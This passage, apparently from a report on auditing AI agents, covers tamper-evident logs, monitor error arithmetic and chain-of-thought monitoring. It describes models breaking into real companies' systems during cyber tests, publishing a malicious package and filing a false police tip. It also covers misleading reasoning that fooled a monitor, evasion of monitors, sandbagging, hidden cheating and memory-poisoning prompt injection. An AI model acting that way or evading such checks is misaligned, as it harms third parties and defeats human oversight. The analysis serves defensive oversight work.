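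A chain cannot reveal events that a program never logged. If a program issued another refund between entries 2 and 3 without logging it, the hashes would still be 257, 487 and 157, and all would be correct. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their measure of completeness, which cannot distinguish a step that did not happen from one that nobody recorded. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run, so that an auditor who sees a start without an end knows that something is missing. But a program that bypasses the harness writes neither marker.

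The chain also preserves false entries along with true ones. In the study that replayed old logs, one check relied on text inside a tool's output to tell where the material had come from. An attacker who planted a single line there could defeat the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by tying each result to the call that produced it, regardless of its text. Shah and Kathrotia leave two other attacks unsolved, in which an attacker floods the log with events or steers the agent onto a route that the harness does not record. Their design also assumes an honest operator who does not rewrite the store, so customers who suspect the company itself would need the outside copy of the hashes.

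### How complete are logs in practice?

*Auditable Agents* offers three kinds of evidence on whether agents' logs would support an audit, all from tools its own authors built. The first came from scanning the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

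The paper treats these findings as indirect evidence, reasoning that a project without basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. The connection is loose, because a tool that accepts a dangerous command unchecked may still log it perfectly, and a secure tool may log nothing. The count is therefore much better evidence about the projects' security than about the completeness of their logs. The scan also didn't cover commercial products, some of which may have better records that outsiders cannot inspect.

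The test of Aegis, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, is more informative. Aegis examines each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It records the arguments, output, time and decision in a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A run of 40 tool calls would take about a third of a second longer, while the model typically needs one to 30 seconds per response. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

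Delay is therefore no excuse for a poor record of tool calls. The result applies only to calls that pass through Aegis, and Aegis identifies the agent that made a call more reliably than the chain of people and agents behind it. The timing also leaves out any wait for a person to decide on a referred call. The 8.3 milliseconds covered both recording the call and checking it before it ran. This complicates the argument that logging justifies broad access, because a company that can accept the delay of this kind of record can apparently accept an automatic check as well.

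To test what can be recovered when logs are lost, researchers had several agents write a text together, with a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the right key could attribute 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent without any log. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, the figure was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method can identify which agent wrote a passage, but not which payments an agent deleted.

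One survey suggests that many companies' logs are far from complete. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported in October on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore claimed general visibility without saying they could audit every action. The survey covered ten markets and came from Illumio, a security company whose products limit which systems can reach one another (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

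Illumio's figures reflect what respondents believed about their own organisations, and the true share could be lower because someone who has never tried to reconstruct an agent's run may not know what is missing. A survey for another security company, Palo Alto Networks, came closer to asking about experience. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, reports that 40% of organisations had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an agent did, as had 46% of those in finance.

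Shared identities are one likely reason. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own names or personal access tokens, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether the engineer or the agent deleted a file. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found in January 2026 that more than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Its survey had 228 responses, and the security company Aembit paid for it and helped write the questions. All three sponsors benefit when customers worry about agents, so the exact percentages deserve caution. But a company can check its own logs for shared identities, and could fix the problem cheaply by giving each agent its own account.

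### What a complete record costs

A complete record contains everything the agent handled, including things the company would rather not keep. If the operations agent connects to the database with a command that includes the password, recording the exact arguments puts the password in the log, and anyone who can read the log can open the database. Results are also sensitive, since a search for duplicate payments returns customers' names and purchases. Broader access for the agent puts more of the company's confidential data in the log, which makes the log more attractive to a thief. Reviewers can also see much of what the agent could read, so the company has to decide how far it trusts them.

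Removing sensitive text before storage reduces the danger but can make the log useless for review. A reviewer cannot tell that a refund went to the wrong customer if every customer appears as "[removed]". OpenTelemetry recommends that live systems with sensitive data keep the content in a separate store with its own access rules and put only a reference in the log. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing some identifiers with keyed hashes, so that a reviewer can see that one customer received three refunds without learning who the customer is. These hashes are calculated with a secret key because anyone could recover a phone number from an ordinary hash by hashing every possible number and looking for a match.

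Nian and colleagues acknowledge but do not resolve the conflict between detailed logs and data minimisation, the principle in privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. Deletion is especially difficult in a hash chain because removing one customer's entry breaks every link after it. The company can avoid this by storing the customer's details elsewhere and putting only their keyed hash in the chain. It can then delete the details without breaking the chain, but the reviewer permanently loses that part of the evidence.

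The volume of data depends heavily on how the company stores it. A model usually receives the whole conversation again at each step. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the conversation ends up 100,000 tokens long. A log that saves the full input at every step stores about 2.55 million tokens, some 25 times as much. Saving each message once and referring to it in later steps avoids nearly all the repetition. Engineers often control volume by keeping only a sample of runs, which is enough to find out why a service is slow. But a company that keeps one run in ten has a 90% chance of discarding the run in which its agent deleted the wrong payments.

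The company also has to decide how long to keep the log, and agents with long-term memory make this harder. Shah and Kathrotia describe an attack in which a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it to memory, and later recalled them on other websites. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days and the agent acts on such a memory in the third month, a reviewer can find the harmful action but not the page that caused it. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the company to keep any part of a run that fed into the agent's memory for as long as the memory exists. If an agent never deletes its memories, the company would have to keep those parts indefinitely, along with any personal data in them.

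## Who reads the logs, and what do they miss?

A harness can record everything an agent does without anyone reading the record. If nobody opens the operations agent's log, the company will learn about the deleted payments when a customer complains, just as it would have without a log. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its logs had contained evidence of serious incidents for months.

### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

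Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, one of Anthropic's testing partners. In each, a model had to break into a machine on an invented network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released versions, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

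The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's longer report in September, the model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so was faulty, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also got into a machine that belonged to an unrelated party, found a password in a file there and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed the settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's personal information.

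The other three incidents happened between April and July. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 struggled to reach the flag at an invented company and came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account. The model had recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

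Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the scanning company's live database.

A test environment shut down the machine that an internal research model was targeting after 24 hours. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It later identified the company as real and stopped.

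The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic had a transcript (its term for the action log of a single run) of every one. Some of the evidence was easy to spot. Eight attempts to quit would have looked odd to anyone reading the January transcript, and Opus 4.7 had written in its reasoning that it had reached a real website. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, although it monitored some high-risk tests, some of them in real time.

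The tests probably seemed a poor use of reviewers' attention because everything in them was supposed to be fictional. Anthropic's internal coding agents worked on its real systems, and the company had built monitoring for those agents first. That order makes sense when attention is limited and the company knows what each agent can reach, but in this case the company did not know.

Sampling would probably have been enough if break-ins had been common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. A reviewer who read ten of those 43 runs at random would have had about a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the nine. Break-ins were far rarer in Anthropic's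 own tests. Anthropic later counted 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access, and Mythos 5 uploaded its package in only one of them. A reviewer who read a random tenth of those runs would probably have missed that one.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

A disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts. On 21 July OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

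The search took about a day, after up to three months in which nobody had looked. The logs were good enough to reveal the incidents quickly, and they later let Anthropic reconstruct each attack in detail and tell the victims what had happened. But the delay in detection depended on when someone thought to search them, and Anthropic might have done so much later if OpenAI had kept quiet. The only quick response came from PyPI, whose security systems automatically removed the malicious package in less than an hour.

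The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to conduct it to save time, and the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that was going to investigate the incidents. It contained the January break-in, by then about seven months old. No reviewer could have found that break-in while its transcript was missing from the search. Anthropic did not know which of its tests could reach the internet, which had led to the incidents and also made it hard to list the transcripts to search.

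Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

At five minutes each, reviewing all 481 million transcripts would have taken people about 40 million hours, or a year's work for some 22,000 reviewers. Reviewing only the 9.2 million would still have taken more than 400 people a year. Five minutes is also very little for runs of this length. The Mythos 5 transcript contained about 1,880 actions, so a reviewer would have had a sixth of a second for each. Anthropic could not have searched on this scale without models to read the transcripts.

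The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since all came from one partner's exercises, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. The result is therefore better evidence that there were few other incidents of this kind than that there was no other serious misconduct. For example, a scan for signs of internet access would probably not flag an agent that deleted the wrong files on an offline machine.

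### The false police tip

On 18 July, three days before OpenAI's disclosure, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a police website about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

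Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions told the model not to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy anything, give personal data or send anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked the transcript against this list might well have approved the model's false witness statement, because recognizing it as destructive requires thinking about what the police would do with it.

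Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, a detection delay of 72 days, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). By then the company had published the results of its search through 481 million transcripts. That search was for break-ins, and a reviewer looking for those can easily miss a model filling in a form open to the public. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

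The tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins and said their real-world impact was minimal. The spam filter helped limit that impact.

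Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic must confirm that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these" before restoring access. Anthropic had the transcripts and could have kept the access while promising to read them more closely, but it chose to require evidence that the monitoring works first. A company that gives an agent broad access because it keeps a log grants the access before it has that evidence. The comparison is limited because a laboratory loses less by disconnecting a test than a business does by disconnecting an agent that serves its customers.

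### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose agents produce a million trajectories, of which 100 are harmful, and a company has a monitor read all of them. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful trajectories. It also has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless trajectory in every hundred. This sounds like a good monitor. Its alarms work out as follows:

true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

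false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than one in a hundred alarms flags a harmful trajectory, and ten harmful trajectories raise no alarm. Checking all 10,089 alarms at five minutes each takes people about 840 hours.

The false alarms outnumber the true ones because harmless trajectories are so much more common than harmful ones. If one trajectory in 100 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, nearly half of the same monitor's alarms would be true. At one in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half of the alarms to be true. A company can usually lower the rate by having the monitor flag only the most suspicious trajectories, but the monitor will then miss more of the harmful ones.

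A smaller company has fewer alarms to check, but the proportion of true ones stays the same. If the operations agent completes 2,000 runs a week and one run in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor raises about 20 false alarms a week, which someone can check in under two hours. It raises a true alarm about once every six weeks, so the person checking has to recognise it after dismissing more than a hundred false ones.

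A second monitor can check the alarms before people see them. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It confirms 81 of the 90 true alarms and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so people need about 15 hours to review them instead of 840. It also dismisses nine true alarms, which raises the number of missed trajectories from 10 to 19.

The monitors' mistakes may not be independent, though. Both may flag the same harmless trajectory, especially if they run on the same model. If the second monitor wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms, about 2,000 would reach people. The company can also make the first monitor more sensitive and use the second to remove the extra false alarms. The last row of the table assumes a first monitor that catches 99% of harmful trajectories and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

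| Review of a million trajectories | Harmful ones found, of 100 | False alarms that reach people | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 840 hours |
| Second monitor with independent mistakes | 81 | 100 | 15 hours |
| Second monitor that shares many of the first one's mistakes | 81 | 2,000 | 173 hours |
| More sensitive first monitor, then an independent second one | 89 | 1,000 | 91 hours |

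The more sensitive arrangement finds almost as many harmful trajectories as the single monitor and takes about a ninth of the human time. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in a similar way, first with a crude scan that let through anything showing signs of internet access, then with a more discerning review. A pattern scan and a language model are also likely to make different mistakes, which helps keep the two checks independent. Even so, if Claude had wrongly flagged 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 92,000 false alarms to check, which would take one person more than four years.

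### What models cost as reviewers, and what they miss

Review by models is cheap compared with review by people. If a trajectory contains 100,000 tokens and the reviewing model costs $1 per million tokens, reading the trajectory costs 10 cents, while five minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour costs $5. At 10 cents each, a model could have read Anthropic's 481 million transcripts for about $48 million and the 9.2 million for under $1 million, which explains the appeal of scanning for simple patterns first.

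Reviewing an agent's work also tends to cost less than the work itself. In the earlier 50-step run, the agent's model processed about 2.55 million tokens, most of them repeated. A reviewing model needs to read the finished conversation only once, which takes 100,000 tokens, or about 4% as many. Model providers often charge less for repeated text, so the difference in cost is smaller than the token counts suggest. But a company that can afford to run an agent can generally afford to have a model read everything the agent did, and has little reason to review only a sample.

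It is harder to establish how well the model reads the logs. Anthropic tested one of its systems for reviewing transcripts afterwards on the first three incidents. In this system, a Claude model flags suspicious actions and a second filter checks the flags. It would have caught two of the incidents but would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, which Anthropic considered the most worrying, because Mythos 5's written reasoning misled it. It caught the internal research model's attack only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. The commands and results alone did not make the harm clear, since a transcript can contain a machine's address without showing who owns it. Three incidents are too few to estimate a catch rate, but the assumed 90% may be too high for a kind of misconduct that the monitor's designers did not foresee.

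A company cannot easily measure what its monitor misses by reading a sample of the trajectories that raised no alarm. In the example with one monitor, about 990,000 trajectories raise no alarm and ten of them are harmful, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one. It is more practical for the company to write or collect harmful trajectories, mix them in with the real ones and count how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flags all of 30 planted cases, the company can be fairly confident that it catches at least 90% of similar cases. The monitor could still miss kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant.

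The company also has to check the reviewing models' judgements. For its September report, Anthropic used models to classify large numbers of statements by the agents. It read outputs the models flagged but could not check every classification by hand, and it warned that some of the classifiers might be badly designed or calibrated.

### When people dismiss a correct alarm

People make the final decision in most schemes of this kind, and they sometimes overrule a monitor that was right. Anthropic had this problem with its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards for success. A flawed environment can let the model earn the reward without doing the task, which teaches it to cheat. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person reviewed each one and made the decision. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it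 could vet them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

These flaws were not rare. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems of various kinds. Reviewers of agents' trajectories would usually find real problems much less often. In the example with a single monitor, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time, so a manager who judged reviewers by accuracy or speed would see nothing wrong. If reviewers dismissed a fifth of the true alarms from the two independent monitors, the monitors and reviewers together would find about 65 of the 100 harmful trajectories.

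Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A company could also require a written reason for each dismissal, although hospital staff entered stock phrases for their overrides, which suggests that reviewers may soon do the same. The planted cases can test reviewers as well as monitors, and they give reviewers a true alarm to find more often than once every six weeks.

Narrower permissions would also help the reviewers. Suppose the 100 harmful trajectories all involve changes to the live database, and the company lets only 50,000 of the million runs make such changes. The monitor then has to check only those runs for this kind of harm. It still catches 90 of the 100, but it raises about 500 false alarms instead of 9,999, and people can check all the alarms in about 49 hours. About one alarm in seven is now true, so reviewers have more reason to take each one seriously. Saltzer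 and Schroeder expected least privilege to help investigators in this way. The saving depends on the company knowing which runs had the access, and Anthropic's list of runs that could reach the internet was missing the one from January.

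## Do recorded reasoning traces help the reviewer or mislead them?

An agent's log can record the reason for an action next to the action itself, whereas a reviewer who wants to know why an employee deleted a payment has to ask. Before the operations agent deletes a row, its trace might read "these two payments have the same order number, so the second is a duplicate". If the query never compares order numbers, the reviewer can see that it doesn't match the stated reason, which is much easier than finding the fault from the query alone.

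A reasoning trace is text the model produces, and it can be incomplete or wrong about why the agent acted. Researchers, who usually call it a chain of thought (CoT), have measured how much it reveals and how often it misleads.

### What reasoning adds to a record of actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that, in almost every setting, monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Models that wrote longer reasoning were also easier to monitor. The paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, and measures it with 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. Some evaluations add a hint to the model's task and check whether a monitor can tell that the hint changed the result. Others use problems with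 only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest ask the monitor to predict something measurable about the output, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its tests.

OpenAI gives two reasons to expect this. Developers train these models to reason before they answer, without penalising what the reasoning says, so training puts little pressure on a model to make its reasoning look good. Training also favours reasoning that leads to a good answer, so the text tends to contain steps that matter to the answer. Both reasons are strongest for hard tasks, which a model can't easily do without writing anything down.

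A trace can be useful without being complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply this fact can still follow the calculation. An omission matters when the reader cannot fill it in, for instance if the operations agent refunds one customer before another because of a line in a document but leaves that line out of its trace.

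### Computation that leaves no text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes billions of calculations that an ordinary log does not record. The reasoning trace feeds into later steps, so it influences what the model does, but it may leave out other things that also influence the model.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) showed that models can do reasoning that doesn't appear in their written output. It tested 13 leading models, making each one answer without written reasoning. In some runs, a string of irrelevant words, such as a list of animals, came before the answer. The string was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them. Many models still became more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points, on tasks such as multiplying four-digit numbers or counting the variables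 in code. With the extra words, Claude Opus 4.5 could also make its answers satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without doing worse on the main task, and anyone reading the output would have seen only the irrelevant words.

It is unclear how the filler helps. In one multiplication test, the gain remained when the researchers stopped the filler from drawing on the question, so it cannot have come from extra work on that question. The tasks were small and artificial, and Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that filler would let a model hide real misconduct from a monitor. An attack lasting hundreds of steps needs far more planning than a multiplication, and a model would probably have to write down much of that planning.

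### How often models omit what influenced them

In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended their test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time, and hints that invited them to agree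 with someone 53.9% of the time.

These rates are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. It adds that a model may mention a hint while checking a finished answer even if it didn't use the hint to reach that answer. The questions are also short and need little reasoning, so the omission rates may overstate the problem for long agent tasks.

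Young also cites results that are more worrying for a reviewer. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward in Chen and colleagues' training mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A shortcut that works may therefore be one of the influences a model is least likely to report.

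Sometimes the reasoning is accurate but the action doesn't match it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a test in which a model worked out all ten answers correctly in its reasoning, then changed two of them to wrong answers in its submission. A reviewer who compared the reasoning with the submission would catch this easily, but one who read only the reasoning would think the model had done well.

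### One monitor, with and without the reasoning

Anthropic replayed its after-the-fact monitor, built around Claude Opus 4.8, on three of the 2026 break-ins and reported that including the agent's reasoning greatly changed the results. When the monitor could read everything, including the reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor therefore treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. If those rates cover the whole run of some 1,880 actions, the number of flags rose from about 19 to about 940. A long harmless run might also produce 19 flags, so that many may not be enough to reveal an attack.

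For the internal research model, the reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged only the passages where the model described the harm it had done, and none of the tool calls or results. In the Opus 4.7 case, the model had openly described its target as real, and the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack when the reasoning was included.

People at Anthropic had made the same mistake as the monitor. In July the company reported that the models had apparently attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

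Anthropic tested the simulation claim by showing each tool result from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly recognised such evidence as real for only about 1% of actions. It described 72% of actions as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

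Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to uploading its malicious package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. So what the model wrote about its surroundings evidently had little effect on what it did. A blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

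Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest and describes its reasoning as biased. A sincere rationalisation can mislead a reviewer as easily as a lie can, though the difference matters to anyone who has to correct the model's training.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, had produced a similar effect with much smaller models. They trained a model to prefer, for example, an immediate payoff over a larger one later, then gave it written rules that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the rules more often and wrote more strained justifications for doing so. A small monitor that read this reasoning approved a growing number of answers that it had correctly flagged without it. With a more capable monitor, this happened in at most two of 60 cases. However, Opus 4.8 is more capable than either of their monitors, and Mythos 5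 still misled it. Whether a monitor is misled may therefore depend on how capable it is relative to the agent.

Recorded reasoning can also cause false alarms. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that monitors frequently flagged harmless reasoning. If the operations agent writes "deleting the whole table would be quicker, but it would destroy valid payments", a monitor may flag it because of the first half alone.

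### Reading the log twice

The reasoning hid one break-in and revealed another, so a company should have its monitor read each trajectory twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate any alarm from either reading.

The reviewer can use disagreements between the two readings to decide what to check. Suppose the operations agent deletes 400 payments and writes that the finance team has confirmed they are duplicates. The deletion looks alarming without the explanation but reasonable with it, so the reviewer can search the tool results for the confirmation. If it isn't there, the explanation doesn't justify the deletion. In the opposite case, the query looks routine but the agent has written "some of these may have been valid", and the reviewer sees cause for alarm only when reading the reasoning.

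The second reading costs less than the first because it leaves out the reasoning. At the earlier price of 10 cents a trajectory, the two together would cost less than 20 cents. False alarms are a bigger expense. If each reading wrongly flags 1% of harmless trajectories, the two together flag between 1% and 2%, which could double the time people spend checking false alarms. The reading without reasoning may well flag more than 1%, because the monitor can't see honest explanations for harmless actions. Without the reasoning, an attack on an invented company in a properly isolated hacking exercise would look much like Mythos 5's attack on a real one. Anthropic replayed only runs that contained a real break-in, so its figures do not show how many harmless runs the monitor would flag without the reasoning.

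There is little evidence for reading twice. The jump from 1% to 50% comes from one monitor and one run. The actions in that run are not independent, because a monitor that accepts the simulation claim once is likely to keep accepting it. The case in which the reasoning helped is also a single run. Howe and Carroll's experiment supports the finding that reasoning can mislead a monitor, and OpenAI's evaluations support the finding that it can help, but neither shows how often a company would encounter these effects. The company could measure this on its own agents with planted cases.

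A reviewer can also question the agent afterward by loading the stored run back into the model and adding a question. OpenAI found that such questions improved monitoring, especially where the original reasoning was short. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to attack the real company, it answered yes 75% of the time. But when asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that the permission did not cover such a system.

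The wording of the question affects the answer, though. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators would not read the reply. A reviewer should therefore treat these answers as leads to check against the log.

### How training can make reasoning less informative

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the grader reads the reasoning and marks down attempts in which the model writes "I'll skip the order-number check", the model can raise its score by doing the check or by skipping it without saying so, and skipping it is often easier. Rewarding reassuring text has the same flaw, because a model can add the text without changing what it does. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment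 by Baker and colleagues in which training models against a monitor that read their reasoning led them to conceal their cheating.

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning, and both disclosed in 2026 that they had sometimes failed. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples.

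Redwood Research thought that someone who inspected 100 random grader inputs would probably have found the larger error, which affected 8% of episodes. The chance of finding it would have been over 99.9%, but the chance of finding the smaller error would have been below 1%. Anthropic traced the exposure to several misconfigurations in its training software, and during its April freeze it added technical safeguards against a repeat.

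Redwood Research concluded that the larger error significantly reduced confidence in Mythos Preview's reasoning as a guide to its intentions, but noted that Anthropic's risk report relied little on that reasoning. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's misleading reasoning, so blaming it on such errors would be premature.

OpenAI discovered with a new automated scan that its graders had been given the reasoning during some training of several recent models, including in 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that this exposure had probably done no substantial damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and estimates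 that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have raised.

The remaining concern is rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected trajectories, or about 15 in every million overall, graders could teach it to stop mentioning the goal without visibly changing the average scores. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed such statements. It also warned that hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough, because developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, and training on final answers can also change the reasoning.

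A new model's reasoning can reveal less than that of the model before it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past the monitors. When GPT-5.4 Thinking came out, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* had reported that models almost universally failed to steer their reasoning on purpose. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% on OpenAI's measure of this ability and Astra scored 60.9%.

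OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Astra may well have behaved better, but a monitor that relies on reasoning would also raise fewer flags if the reasoning revealed less. A company that tested its log review on one model therefore has to test it again before giving the next model the same access.

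### What customers can obtain

Most of these findings come from developers and researchers who could read complete reasoning traces. A customer may receive the full trace, a summary or nothing, depending on the provider and the model.

Open-weight models give the most access to reasoning, because a company that runs the model itself can store every token it writes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) used open models, so their complete reasoning was available. For its 2025 comparison, OpenAI named three models from other developers that gave access to their full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The last two are open-weight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations older than the Claude models in the break-ins. Providers of closed models have a commercial reason to withhold the full reasoning, since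 competitors could train models on it. Access to one model's reasoning doesn't guarantee access to its successor's, so a company should run a test task on each model it uses and check what reaches the log.

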